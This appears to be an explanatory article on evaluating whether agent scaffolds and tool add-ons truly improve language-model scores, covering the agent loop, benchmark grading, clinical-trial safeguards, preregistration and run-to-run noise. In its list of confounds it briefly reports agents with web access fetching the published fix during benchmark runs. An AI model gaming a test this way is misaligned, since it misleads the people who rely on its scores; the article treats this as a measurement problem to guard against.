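# Judging whether agent scaffolds and tool add-ons really improve model performance

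## What scaffolds and add-ons are, and what counts as an improvement

A scaffold is the software around a language model that turns it into an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps and acts on files, programs or websites. A language model alone takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The scaffold supplies instructions, tools, memory and a control loop. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and the open-source OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent are all scaffolds for programming. An add-on is one component added to an existing scaffold, such as a new prompt or a tool that stores notes between sessions.

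Many engineers call a scaffold a "harness". According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), "scaffold" emerged as a name for what developers assemble before the model runs, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions, while "harness" increasingly means the whole layer around the model. Some writers still distinguish the two, but the distinction is hard to maintain in a running agent because the software keeps rebuilding the prompt and the tool list. "Scaffold" can therefore refer to the whole layer.

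Developers often claim that a new scaffold or add-on makes a model perform better, but researchers disagree about how much this software matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argued that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model when the models are of similar strength. A few months later, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that swapping one production scaffold for another changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same scaffold. To judge between such findings, readers need to know what the scaffold does during a task and what the score measures.

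### One task through the loop

Anthropic published a log of an agent fixing a bug in an open-source Python project. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, and a simple scaffold made up of a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files.

The scaffold assembled the prompt from the bug report, a suggested workflow and descriptions of the two tools. The model asked to view the folder structure. The scaffold carried out the request, added the listing to the conversation and sent everything back to the model. The model then asked the scaffold to create a short script to reproduce the bug, and then to run it. The script failed in the way the bug report described. The model edited the source code, reran the script to check the fix, and submitted its work after 12 steps. Other tasks took more than 100 turns, and in some the model kept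 trying until it ran out of room for more text.

Current agents still work this way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's Codex. When the model replies with a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message, which ends the turn. The prompt keeps growing because each query includes the conversation so far. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, so when the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction.

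Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, put the loop into a formal definition. A scaffold h is a triple of procedures (C, U, T). At step t the agent is in a state s_t, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget, and the loop runs as follows:

1. C builds the context c_t from s_t. This is the text that the model receives.
2. The model draws an action a_t from its probability distribution over responses to c_t.
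3. U executes a_t, collects the result and updates the state to s_{t+1}.
4. T checks whether to stop. If not, the loop returns to C.

The model performs step 2, and the scaffold handles the rest. The word "draws" means that the same context can produce different actions, so two attempts at one task can diverge early and end differently.

Even a routine part of the scaffold can determine whether a run succeeds. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the model Kimi K3 had worked out its design for a repair and then issued the same malformed edit command four times. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures, so it stopped the agent before the model had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds.

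### The parts that developers change

- The system prompt holds standing instructions. The research group Epoch AI, in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* set-up, tells the model about the bug, the token budget and the tools, and also tells it to leave the project's tests alone. Without that line a model might rename a function while tidying the code and fail the grading with a conceptually correct fix.
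- Tools are functions that the model can request, together with the text that explains them. Anthropic's engineers noticed that their model sometimes got relative file paths wrong after changing folders, so they made the tool demand absolute paths.
- Memory carries information past the end of a session or past the limit of the context window, as saved notes, searchable records or summaries.
- A context file is a document, usually kept with the project, that describes its conventions and commands. The scaffold copies it into the prompt.
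- A skill packages instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of job. The agent loads it when that job comes up.
- Planning steps make the model write down what it intends to do. Codex has a tool for updating a task plan, and the experimental scaffold that Wang and colleagues built shows the current plan to the model on every turn.
- Checking steps run tests, or ask the same model or another one to review the work before the agent finishes.
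- Several agents can share a task. A main agent might hand all searching to a subagent that has its own conversation and returns only what it found.

These parts interact, so an add-on rarely changes only one of them. A new tool lengthens the prompt, and stored memories take up context that the model could have used for code. Wang and colleagues tested a design that hides tools behind a search function to save context, and found that it could increase token use or reduce accuracy.

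### From finished work to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for grading them. SWE-bench Verified, which many studies of coding agents use, has 500 tasks from real Python projects. One task involves a bug in the web framework Django, which accepts usernames that end in an invisible line break. The agent gets the bug report and the code from before the human fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. One set of tests fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Another set passes on the original code and should still pass after the fix, which catches fixes that break something else. The model sees neither set, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. The pass rate is the share of tasks the agent solves, so a rise from 80% to 82% is a gain of 2 percentage points,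 or ten tasks out of 500.

Graders usually give more weight to what the agent did than to what it reported. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked," where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

A benchmark's tests can reject correct fixes. OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found material faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark, partly because of these faults and partly because models had seen some of the answers in training. Two scaffolds being compared face the same faulty tests, so the faults need not favour either. But an add-on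 that happened to steer the model towards the expected names would score higher without fixing more bugs.

### The scaffold effect

Let S(M, h) be the average score of model M in scaffold h, taken over all tasks of some kind and over the randomness in the model's output, with a given budget. If h₀ is the scaffold before a change and h₁ the scaffold after it, then

scaffold effect = S(M, h₁) − S(M, h₀)

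with the model, the distribution of tasks and the budget the same in both terms. For an add-on, h₁ is simply h₀ plus the add-on. Nobody observes S directly. A benchmark run only estimates it, from a limited number of tasks and often from a single attempt at each.

The model has to stay fixed because the same change of scaffold can help one model and hurt another. Li and colleagues ran several models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line work. Moving from OpenHands to a sparser scaffold called PI raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 49.2% to 60.3% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 57.1% to 30.2%. The model's settings need to stay fixed as well. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind that puzzle-game benchmark, reports that the model scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 62.7% with maximum effort in the same scaffold.

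A scaffold's effect also depends on the task. Li and colleagues found that, with Kimi K3, the scaffold openJiuwen beat PI by 24.8 points on 19 life-science tasks but trailed it by 2.3 points on 18 computing and mathematics tasks. With so few tasks, the exact figures are not very reliable, but a gain on one kind of work is weak evidence of a gain on another.

The budget covers the tokens, money, time and number of attempts the agent is allowed. If the new scaffold may use three times as many tokens, the difference in score combines the effects of its design and the extra computation. When Anthropic reported a score of 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, it listed the conditions: two tools, all 500 problems, an average over 10 trials, a thinking budget of 200,000 tokens and a prompt addition urging the model to use its tools as much as possible. Anyone who tests an add-on against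 that figure would need to match these conditions.

Researchers comparing scaffolds must use some judgement in deciding what to hold fixed. Wang and colleagues kept the model, the serving software, the context window and a one-hour time limit constant, but let each scaffold keep its own prompts, retry rules and output limits because they considered these part of the product. That seems reasonable for choosing between products, but a researcher who wants to know why one does better would have to control more.

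### Higher average, best performance, or value for money

"This add-on improves performance" can mean that it raises the average score, that it shows the best the model can do, or that it is worth its cost. People confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

A claim about the average is a claim about the scaffold effect as defined above. It describes what a user should expect from an ordinary attempt, so one impressive success does little to support it.

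The best a model can do is the highest score it would reach with any sensible scaffold, so a single good scaffold can overturn an earlier conclusion. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 in the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored 38.3% once the scaffold kept the reasoning and summarised old messages. The lower score was therefore due in large part to the scaffold. ARC Prize now publishes results from a common scaffold, which compares models on equal terms, and from scaffolds that use the features each provider built for its own model.

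"Best" can also mean the best of several attempts. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times, the latter by Anthropic's calculation. Comparing a new scaffold's best-of-three rate of 98% with an old scaffold's single-attempt rate of 75% would show a 23-point gain even if the new scaffold made no difference.

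Value for money depends on prices and on what a solved task is worth to the buyer. On Terminal-Bench 4, Li and colleagues recorded GPT-6 Astra at 60.3% for $4.66 a task in PI and at 52.4% for $19.94 a task in DeepSeek Harness, so PI was better value there whatever a solved task was worth. An add-on can also be worthwhile if it cuts costs without changing the score. Liu and Han found that for one model the most expensive of three scaffolds cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest, so the savings could be large.

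An add-on can be an improvement by one measure and not by another. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks at $1 a task. An add-on makes it write three solutions and keep the most promising one, and it now solves 56 at $3.50 a task. The average has risen by 6 points, but if another scaffold already gets the same model to solve 65, the add-on reveals nothing new about the model's limits. The six extra solutions cost $250 in total, or about $42 each, which is cheap for a firm that would otherwise pay an engineer for an afternoon but too expensive for a hobbyist. Conversely, an add-on that lowers the average but gets the model through a few tasks it had never solved before is a poor purchase, even though it shows that the model can do more than was previously known.

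### Other reasons for a higher score

Suppose the score with the add-on really is higher than the score without it. The add-on may still have contributed nothing.

- Chance may have produced the gap. When Liu and Han reran unchanged set-ups on 45 hard tasks, the outcome flipped on 13% of them at the median.
- The new version may have used more computation, and the old one might have gained just as much from the same extra tokens.
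- The developer may have tuned the add-on to the test, by trying many versions on the same tasks and keeping the winner.
- The answers may have leaked. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han caught 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetching the published fix.
- The comparison may have been weak. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A rival tested only against the 19.1% version would have looked superb.
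- The developer may have reported selectively, running five benchmarks and publishing the two that went well.

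## What clinical trials and the replication crises teach

Medical researchers have to rule out other explanations before they credit a drug with a cure. A patient who recovers after taking it might have recovered anyway, or might have been healthier at the start than patients who didn't take it. Researchers usually address this with a randomised controlled trial, in which they assign patients by chance to the new treatment or a comparison group and then compare how the groups fare. They have also added safeguards to these trials, each meant to prevent a particular mistake. Most of these safeguards can also be used when testing scaffolds, though some are easier to apply than others.

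### Making the comparison fair

In a clinical trial, a concurrent control group receives the comparison treatment over the same period that other patients receive the new one. Without this group, researchers might compare this year's patients with old records and credit the drug with the effects of other changes in the hospital. Comparing a new scaffold's score with one published months earlier is the same mistake. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports between 1.5 and 18 releases a week across five open-source coding scaffolds, so a scaffold's code can change within days while its name stays the same. The old and new set-ups therefore need to run side by side, with exact versions on record, but researchers rarely report the versions. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) reviewed 325 published experiments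 with coding agents and found exact scaffold versions for only 15 and dates for only five. In 115 of the 325, at least one comparison changed the model along with the scaffold.

Randomisation stops doctors from steering healthier patients towards the new drug. Scaffold tests need it less, because testers can run every task with both set-ups. The order of the runs still matters, because if all the old set-up's runs come first, a temporary slowdown at the model's provider or an unannounced update could affect only one set-up. *FIRE* (2026), a test of an add-on that nudges OpenAI's Codex at certain moments in a run, therefore randomised the order of conditions within each round of attempts.

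Blinding means that patients, doctors or assessors do not know who received which treatment, since hope can bias their judgement. When a program's own tests decide whether a fix works, there is nobody to blind. Blinding matters when a human or a model judges the answer, because a scaffold can leave recognisable traces in it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) used several trial methods to compare direct questioning with three scaffolds on safety benchmarks, and removed such traces before a model judged the responses. Only about a fifth of the responses needed a judge, and a fixed rule scored the rest.

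The person analysing the results can be biased too. In a side experiment, Gringras found that faulty text-matching code had produced a spurious 48-point gap. Developers might not have looked for the fault if the gap had favoured their own add-on.

A placebo is a dummy pill that separates the effect of a drug's ingredient from the effects of simply being treated. A dummy prompt can't raise a model's hopes, but an add-on brings other changes, such as a longer prompt or an extra request to check the work. An active control keeps those changes and removes the ingredient being tested. *FIRE* included a sham version that intervened at the same moments as the real add-on, with generic review text of similar length. Experiments on context files and skills use neutral text for the same purpose, and a compute-matched baseline controls for extra tokens.

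Doctors also want to know whether a new drug beats the best existing one, which they can't learn from comparing it with a placebo. Likewise, a scaffold developer who wants people to switch should test against a properly set up rival.

### Deciding in advance what will count

A heart trial might record deaths, strokes, blood pressure and many other measures, and with enough of them, one will probably improve by luck. Researchers therefore name a primary outcome before they start. For a scaffold, that means naming the benchmark, scoring method, budget and number of attempts in advance. If a useless add-on is tested on five independent benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of showing a false gain, the chance of at least one false gain is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

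Preregistering a measure does not make it accurate. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a preregistered effect that appeared under the planned scoring method but disappeared when the researchers scored against the ground truth.

Trial registration puts the plan in a public, dated record before the data exist. This makes it hard to change the primary outcome unnoticed and leaves evidence of trials that are never published. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a 30-item checklist for reporting trials, includes the registration number and date and where to find the protocol and analysis plan. A few scaffold studies now follow this practice. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) was preregistered, and *Harness or Model?* (2026) had a deposited protocol with a log of amendments. One amendment cut the repeats from three to two, which raised the smallest effect the study could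 reliably detect to about 12 points. A reader who knows this will give little weight to a 5-point gap in either direction.

There can be good reasons to change a registered plan. After registering, Gringras realised that the items meant to test sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) tested factual recall instead. Gringras added a proper sycophancy benchmark in an addendum, kept the old items as a control and disclosed the change.

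Trials also analyse everyone enrolled, including patients who stopped taking the drug, a practice called intention-to-treat analysis. If a harsh drug drives the sickest patients out of the trial, those who remain will look healthy whatever the drug does. Agents drop out by crashing or running out of time. For example, an old scaffold might solve 55 of 100 tasks, while a new one crashes on 20 and solves 48 of the other 80. Excluding the crashes gives the new scaffold a score of 60%, which beats the old one, but counting them as failures lowers its score to 48%, which doesn't.

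Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a provider outage, and dropping those is reasonable. One analysis in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) filtered out about 27% of runs as infrastructure errors. It kept timeouts and graded whatever the agent had left behind, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed. Dropping that many runs is harmless in a comparison only if the errors affect both scaffolds equally, and a scaffold that starts more processes could well cause more sandbox crashes. *FIRE* counted timeouts as failures and replaced a run only if it had ended before the model got a fair attempt, under a rule fixed beforehand.

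Equivalence testing guards against mistaking "no significant difference" for "no difference". By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that extreme less than 5% of the time. Small studies often fail to reach significance even when the effect is real. In an equivalence test, researchers state the largest difference they consider negligible and claim equivalence only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction.

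Gringras set the margin at 2 points and collected 60,112 scored responses from six models. A scaffold called ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool use, lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. That drop was statistically significant but within the margin, so it was probably real and too small to matter. A scaffold that splits each question among separate calls lowered the average by 7.3 points, but on the sycophancy items it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Even a well-measured average may therefore be a poor guide to how a scaffold affects any one model.

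Anyone who claims that a cheaper scaffold is just as good needs to run this kind of test on many tasks. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of the scaffold Qwen Code with the same model and found no significant improvement in tasks solved, while token use nearly doubled. The increase in token use is clear, but the absence of any gain is less certain because each release was tested on only 50 tasks, so a single task was worth 2 percentage points.

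### What happened when researchers checked

Psychologists learned how much can go wrong without these safeguards when they repeated one another's work. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, tried to replicate 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. Teams chose from small batches of articles, taken in order of publication, which made it harder to pick easy targets. They used the original materials where they could, asked the original researchers to review their plans, and registered the plans before collecting data.

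Of the original studies, 97% reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197.

A failed replication does not prove the original wrong, since conditions may have differed or the second study may have missed a real effect. The group also tried other measures. The replication teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated, and 68% were significant when the old and new data were pooled, on the generous assumption that the original results were unbiased. The strength of the original evidence predicted success better than the experience of either the original or the replication team. A barely significant scaffold claim therefore should not be trusted much more because it comes from a famous laboratory.

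Some evidence on registration comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, gathered 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the same US institute. A significant benefit on the primary outcome appeared in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which were registered in advance, and in only 2 of the 25 published later, all of which were registered in advance.

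Other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the funding institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin found that placebo use had hardly changed, at 60% of trials before and 64% after, but they did not say that registration caused the drop. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If the investigators had been free to choose their primary measure after seeing the results, the success rate might have looked much as it did in the earlier trials.

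Psychology has since gone further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. The evidence on preregistration without the journal's commitment is mixed. Some comparisons in psychology found fewer positive results among preregistered studies, and others found no difference.

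### How often a positive finding is true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for how far to trust a significant result. Let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests, α the false positive rate, and 1 − β the statistical power. The probability that a positive finding is true, also called the positive predictive value or PPV, is

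PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

Suppose developers test 100 prompting tricks, of which 10 really help, with power of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 5%. They will detect about 5 of the 10 good tricks, and about 4.5 of the 90 useless ones will look good by chance. About 5 of every 9.5 apparent successes are therefore real, or 53%, which matches the formula with R = 10/90. Nearly half of the tricks that seemed to work do nothing, even though nobody cheated.

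Ioannidis then added bias. Let u be the share of otherwise negative analyses that are presented as positive because of selective reporting or a convenient choice of method. If u is 0.1, the 100 tricks yield 5.5 true successes and about 13 false ones, and the PPV drops to 30%. Competition has a similar effect. If five teams each test every trick and the public hears of any trick that worked for at least one team, there will be about 9.7 true successes and 20.4 false ones, for a PPV of 32%. In 2005, Ioannidis warned about fields whose methods are still experimental and which report only their best results, and gave artificial intelligence methods as the example.

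Repeating the test helps a great deal, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed for research in general in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. If the 9.5 apparent successes are retested with the same power and no bias, about 2.5 true ones and 0.2 false ones pass, which raises the PPV to 92%. However, half of the real improvements fail the second test, so a larger second test would be better.

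Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are common but called the proof based on this formula partly circular, because its model severely limits how much any study can count as evidence. Ioannidis (2007), in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that even without bias, the PPV probably stays below 50% for most research other than large randomised trials. Whether it does depends on R, which is rarely known. If 50 of the 100 prompting tricks helped, the same test would give a PPV of 91%.

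The formula also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains. An add-on might have a real effect of a tenth of a point, which is too small to be useful. For scaffolds, the formula is more useful for showing what makes a claim less credible (low power, many attempts, selective reporting) than for estimating how many published claims are wrong.

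### Preregistration when reruns are cheap

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* and the accompanying conference talk *Preregister Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments with AI agents need preregistration even more than psychology does. The danger of searching for a good result grows with the number of defensible choices a researcher has and how easy it is to try another. Psychologists have plenty of choices, but they must recruit people for every new attempt. With agents, another attempt can take seconds and cost pennies, and there are more choices to make, including the model, the wording of the prompt, the randomness setting, what to do about refusals, and how to score the answers.

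Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing models for anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull later estimates towards it. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have reported that models share this human bias, lack it or have the reverse, depending on which versions they picked.

Vaccaro writes about behavioural experiments that use models in place of human participants, and regards ordinary benchmarking as safer because its test sets and metrics are fixed. Scaffold tests fall between the two. The tasks may be fixed, but the developer still chooses the benchmark, the prompts, the budget and the retry rules, and Baltes and Treude note that the documentation for Claude Code alone listed 185 settings in October 2026. Reruns also cost more than pennies. Li and colleagues recorded $4.66 a task for GPT-6 Astra in PI, so one pass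 through their 63 tasks would cost nearly $300. That might deter a student from rerunning a test, but probably not a company with a product to launch.

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers must register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the computing budget and the rules for excluding responses, and disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried. One objection is that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, since expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. Another objection is that sharing code already lets anyone check the result. Shared code lets others repeat the final version, but it does not reveal the versions that the researcher tried and dropped.

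A harder problem is that researchers can run the whole experiment on an existing model, find a version that works and only then register it. The disclosure rule relies on them to admit this. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the experiment first and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In the paper's sample, the median wait for such a model was 10.3 days.

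They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. For the first, models had to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which were presumably all written by humans. For the second, models had to say which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, 23 cases wrongly showed an effect on the first question and 44 on the second. When the same set-up was tried on the next model, the false effect did not recur in 17 of the 23 cases and 32 of the 44.

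The second figure is about what chance would produce. The threshold for a false effect was 53 answers out of 100 where the true rate was 50, and a fair coin gives 53 or more heads about 31% of the time. A fluke would therefore fail to recur in about 69% of cases, close to the observed 73%. The protocol worked, but perhaps mostly by exposing flukes that any fresh test would have exposed.

A scaffold's effect depends on the model, so a gain that disappears on the next model may still have been real on the old one. Held-out tasks are a better check for someone who only wants to know about the current model. Retesting when the next model is released shows whether the gain lasts, which is often what a buyer cares about.

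### Where the analogy fails

A model can start the same task afresh under each scaffold, but a patient can't repeat the same illness under a different treatment. Some trials give each patient both treatments in turn, but the first may have lasting effects, and the method doesn't work if the first treatment cures the patient. Running both scaffolds on the same tasks allows a paired comparison, which removes differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose two scaffolds get the same result on 90 of 100 tasks, and of the other ten, the new one alone solves eight and the old one alone solves two. The 6-point gain comes entirely from those ten tasks, which a reader can inspect.

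Pairing has limits. A single pair shows little, because attempts also differ by chance. Memory tools are designed to carry information from one task to the next, so the tasks are no longer separate. Testing these tools requires starting each sequence of tasks with an empty memory, and preferably running the tasks in several orders. In trials with human users, people remember what they did last time, so randomisation matters as much as it does in medicine.

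The other difference works against scaffold research: models change so quickly that a careful trial of an add-on can be out of date before anyone reads it. A drug is the same molecule ten years later, and the psychologists who began replicating in 2011 could still study much the same kind of people as in 2008. Gringras tested the version of Claude Opus 4.6 available in February 2026. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 by the end of May, according to the dates that Thomas and colleagues list.

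Unlike medical researchers, people who test scaffolds can at least make their trials easy to repeat. Baltes and Treude propose a shared, open-source reference scaffold with fixed releases. Researchers would add one separately versioned feature to it at a time, and whenever a new model came out, anyone could rerun the comparison with and without the feature.

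## How much scores vary when nothing has changed

When the same model runs again in the same scaffold on the same tasks, its score usually changes. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, two runs typically differ by a point or two, and occasionally by five or six. A developer who reports a 2-point gain from one run with an add-on and one run without it may have measured only this variation.

### Why identical runs differ

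Much of the variation comes from how models generate text. They produce it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared repeated runs token by token in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. With the coding model DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature, two runs on the same task typically first differed at the fifth token.

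A small early difference can grow, because every later step depends on the conversation so far. In one task, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django's Paginator class, and two runs matched for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second searched the whole folder, found the right place and passed.

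Both runs used temperature 0, at which the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory they should have been identical. They differed because of how the servers do arithmetic. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the chips split up long sums. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab that batch sizes change with server load, so a customer's results depend partly on how many other people are using the server.

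These rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which token a model picks when two are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. They ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across the 12, one model's score had a standard deviation of 9 points on a short mathematics competition but only 1 point on a test of 500 questions. More precise arithmetic removed almost all the variation. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how server operators can also make the sums independent of batch size. People who rent a model through a provider can rarely choose these settings.

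Setting the temperature to 0 does not stop scores from varying between runs, and it can change the performance being measured. Bjarnason and colleagues found no set-up whose scores varied less at temperature 0, and in one scaffold DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Agents also depend on software and services that change from day to day. *Benchmarks as Software* describes test environments that drifted after release because outside packages had changed. A model provider's service can also perform worse at some times than at others. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 5.4% of 4,116 results flipped between two runs of single questions, but two runs can't show whether the models normally vary that much or the provider had a temporary problem during one run. Reruns spread over several days would help separate these causes.

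Graders also add some noise. A test may pass code on one run and fail the same code on another, and a model acting as judge may score the same answer differently. In at least one benchmark, though, the agent's inconsistency added more noise than the grader's. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one set-up five times and reported a mean quality score of 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. About 60% of the variance came from whether the agent passed formal checks of task completion, and much less came from the judge's scores.

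### What the machine contributes

Agents install packages and run test suites, so they need memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in Anthropic's computing cluster. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster shut a task down as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's provider allowed brief spikes.

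The engineers ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from a strictly enforced limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the pass rate changed no more than it would by chance, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit then cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the pass rate by almost 4 points, which suggests that the extra resources made the tasks easier. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, and on a small machine they run out of memory before writing any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

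The pass rate was 6 points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Providing five times the baseline memory raised the SWE-bench score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they did not measure this.

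Running two scaffolds on the same machine solves only part of the problem, because one may need more memory or time than the other. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0 and now gives every task eight hours, so that frontier models rarely or never time out.

### What reruns have found

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 set-ups ten times on all of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. A set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B, for instance, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in the R2E-Gym scaffold.

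The gap between the best and worst of ten runs overstates how far two runs usually differ. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, two runs differ by about 1.7 points on average and by more than 4.2 points about one time in 20. Differences this large still cast doubt on many of the gains developers announce.

These models are weaker than today's best, which may be steadier on some work. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 50 desktop-computer tasks five times and got the same score every time on 48. Results were less steady in *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery that reran four agents with fresh random noise in the tasks. Each agent's overall solve rate changed little, but individual outcomes often flipped, and the two leading agents, GPT and Claude, were less consistent than the two cheaper ones.

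What seems to matter most is how many tasks lie at the edge of an agent's ability. If p_i is the chance that the agent passes task i, then over n tasks

variance of the pass rate between runs = (1/n²) × Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

A task that the agent always passes or always fails adds nothing to the variation in its score, while one it passes half the time adds the most. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so all the variation came from the other 35. The standard deviation of the score over a session of 512 attempts was 1.0 points. It would have been 1.75 points if every attempt had the same chance of success.

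Scores vary more on benchmarks with fewer tasks. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports standard deviations of 3.5 to 4.1 points on 87 tasks, which is roughly what one would expect if a 500-task benchmark were cut to that size.

When a team has only one task, averaging over tasks can't reduce the noise in its scores. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored each result by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The study included 584 runs, and its most intensive part tested each combination of three scaffolds and two models 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest average scores.

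Comparing two scaffolds on the same model by the average of three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling them apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. Those figures describe one task, and a benchmark with hundreds of tasks averages much of this noise away. Making three attempts and keeping the best one that obeyed the rules still reliably gave a better program.

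### Error bars and paired comparisons

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to apply standard statistical methods to benchmark scores. The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to stray from the true value. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

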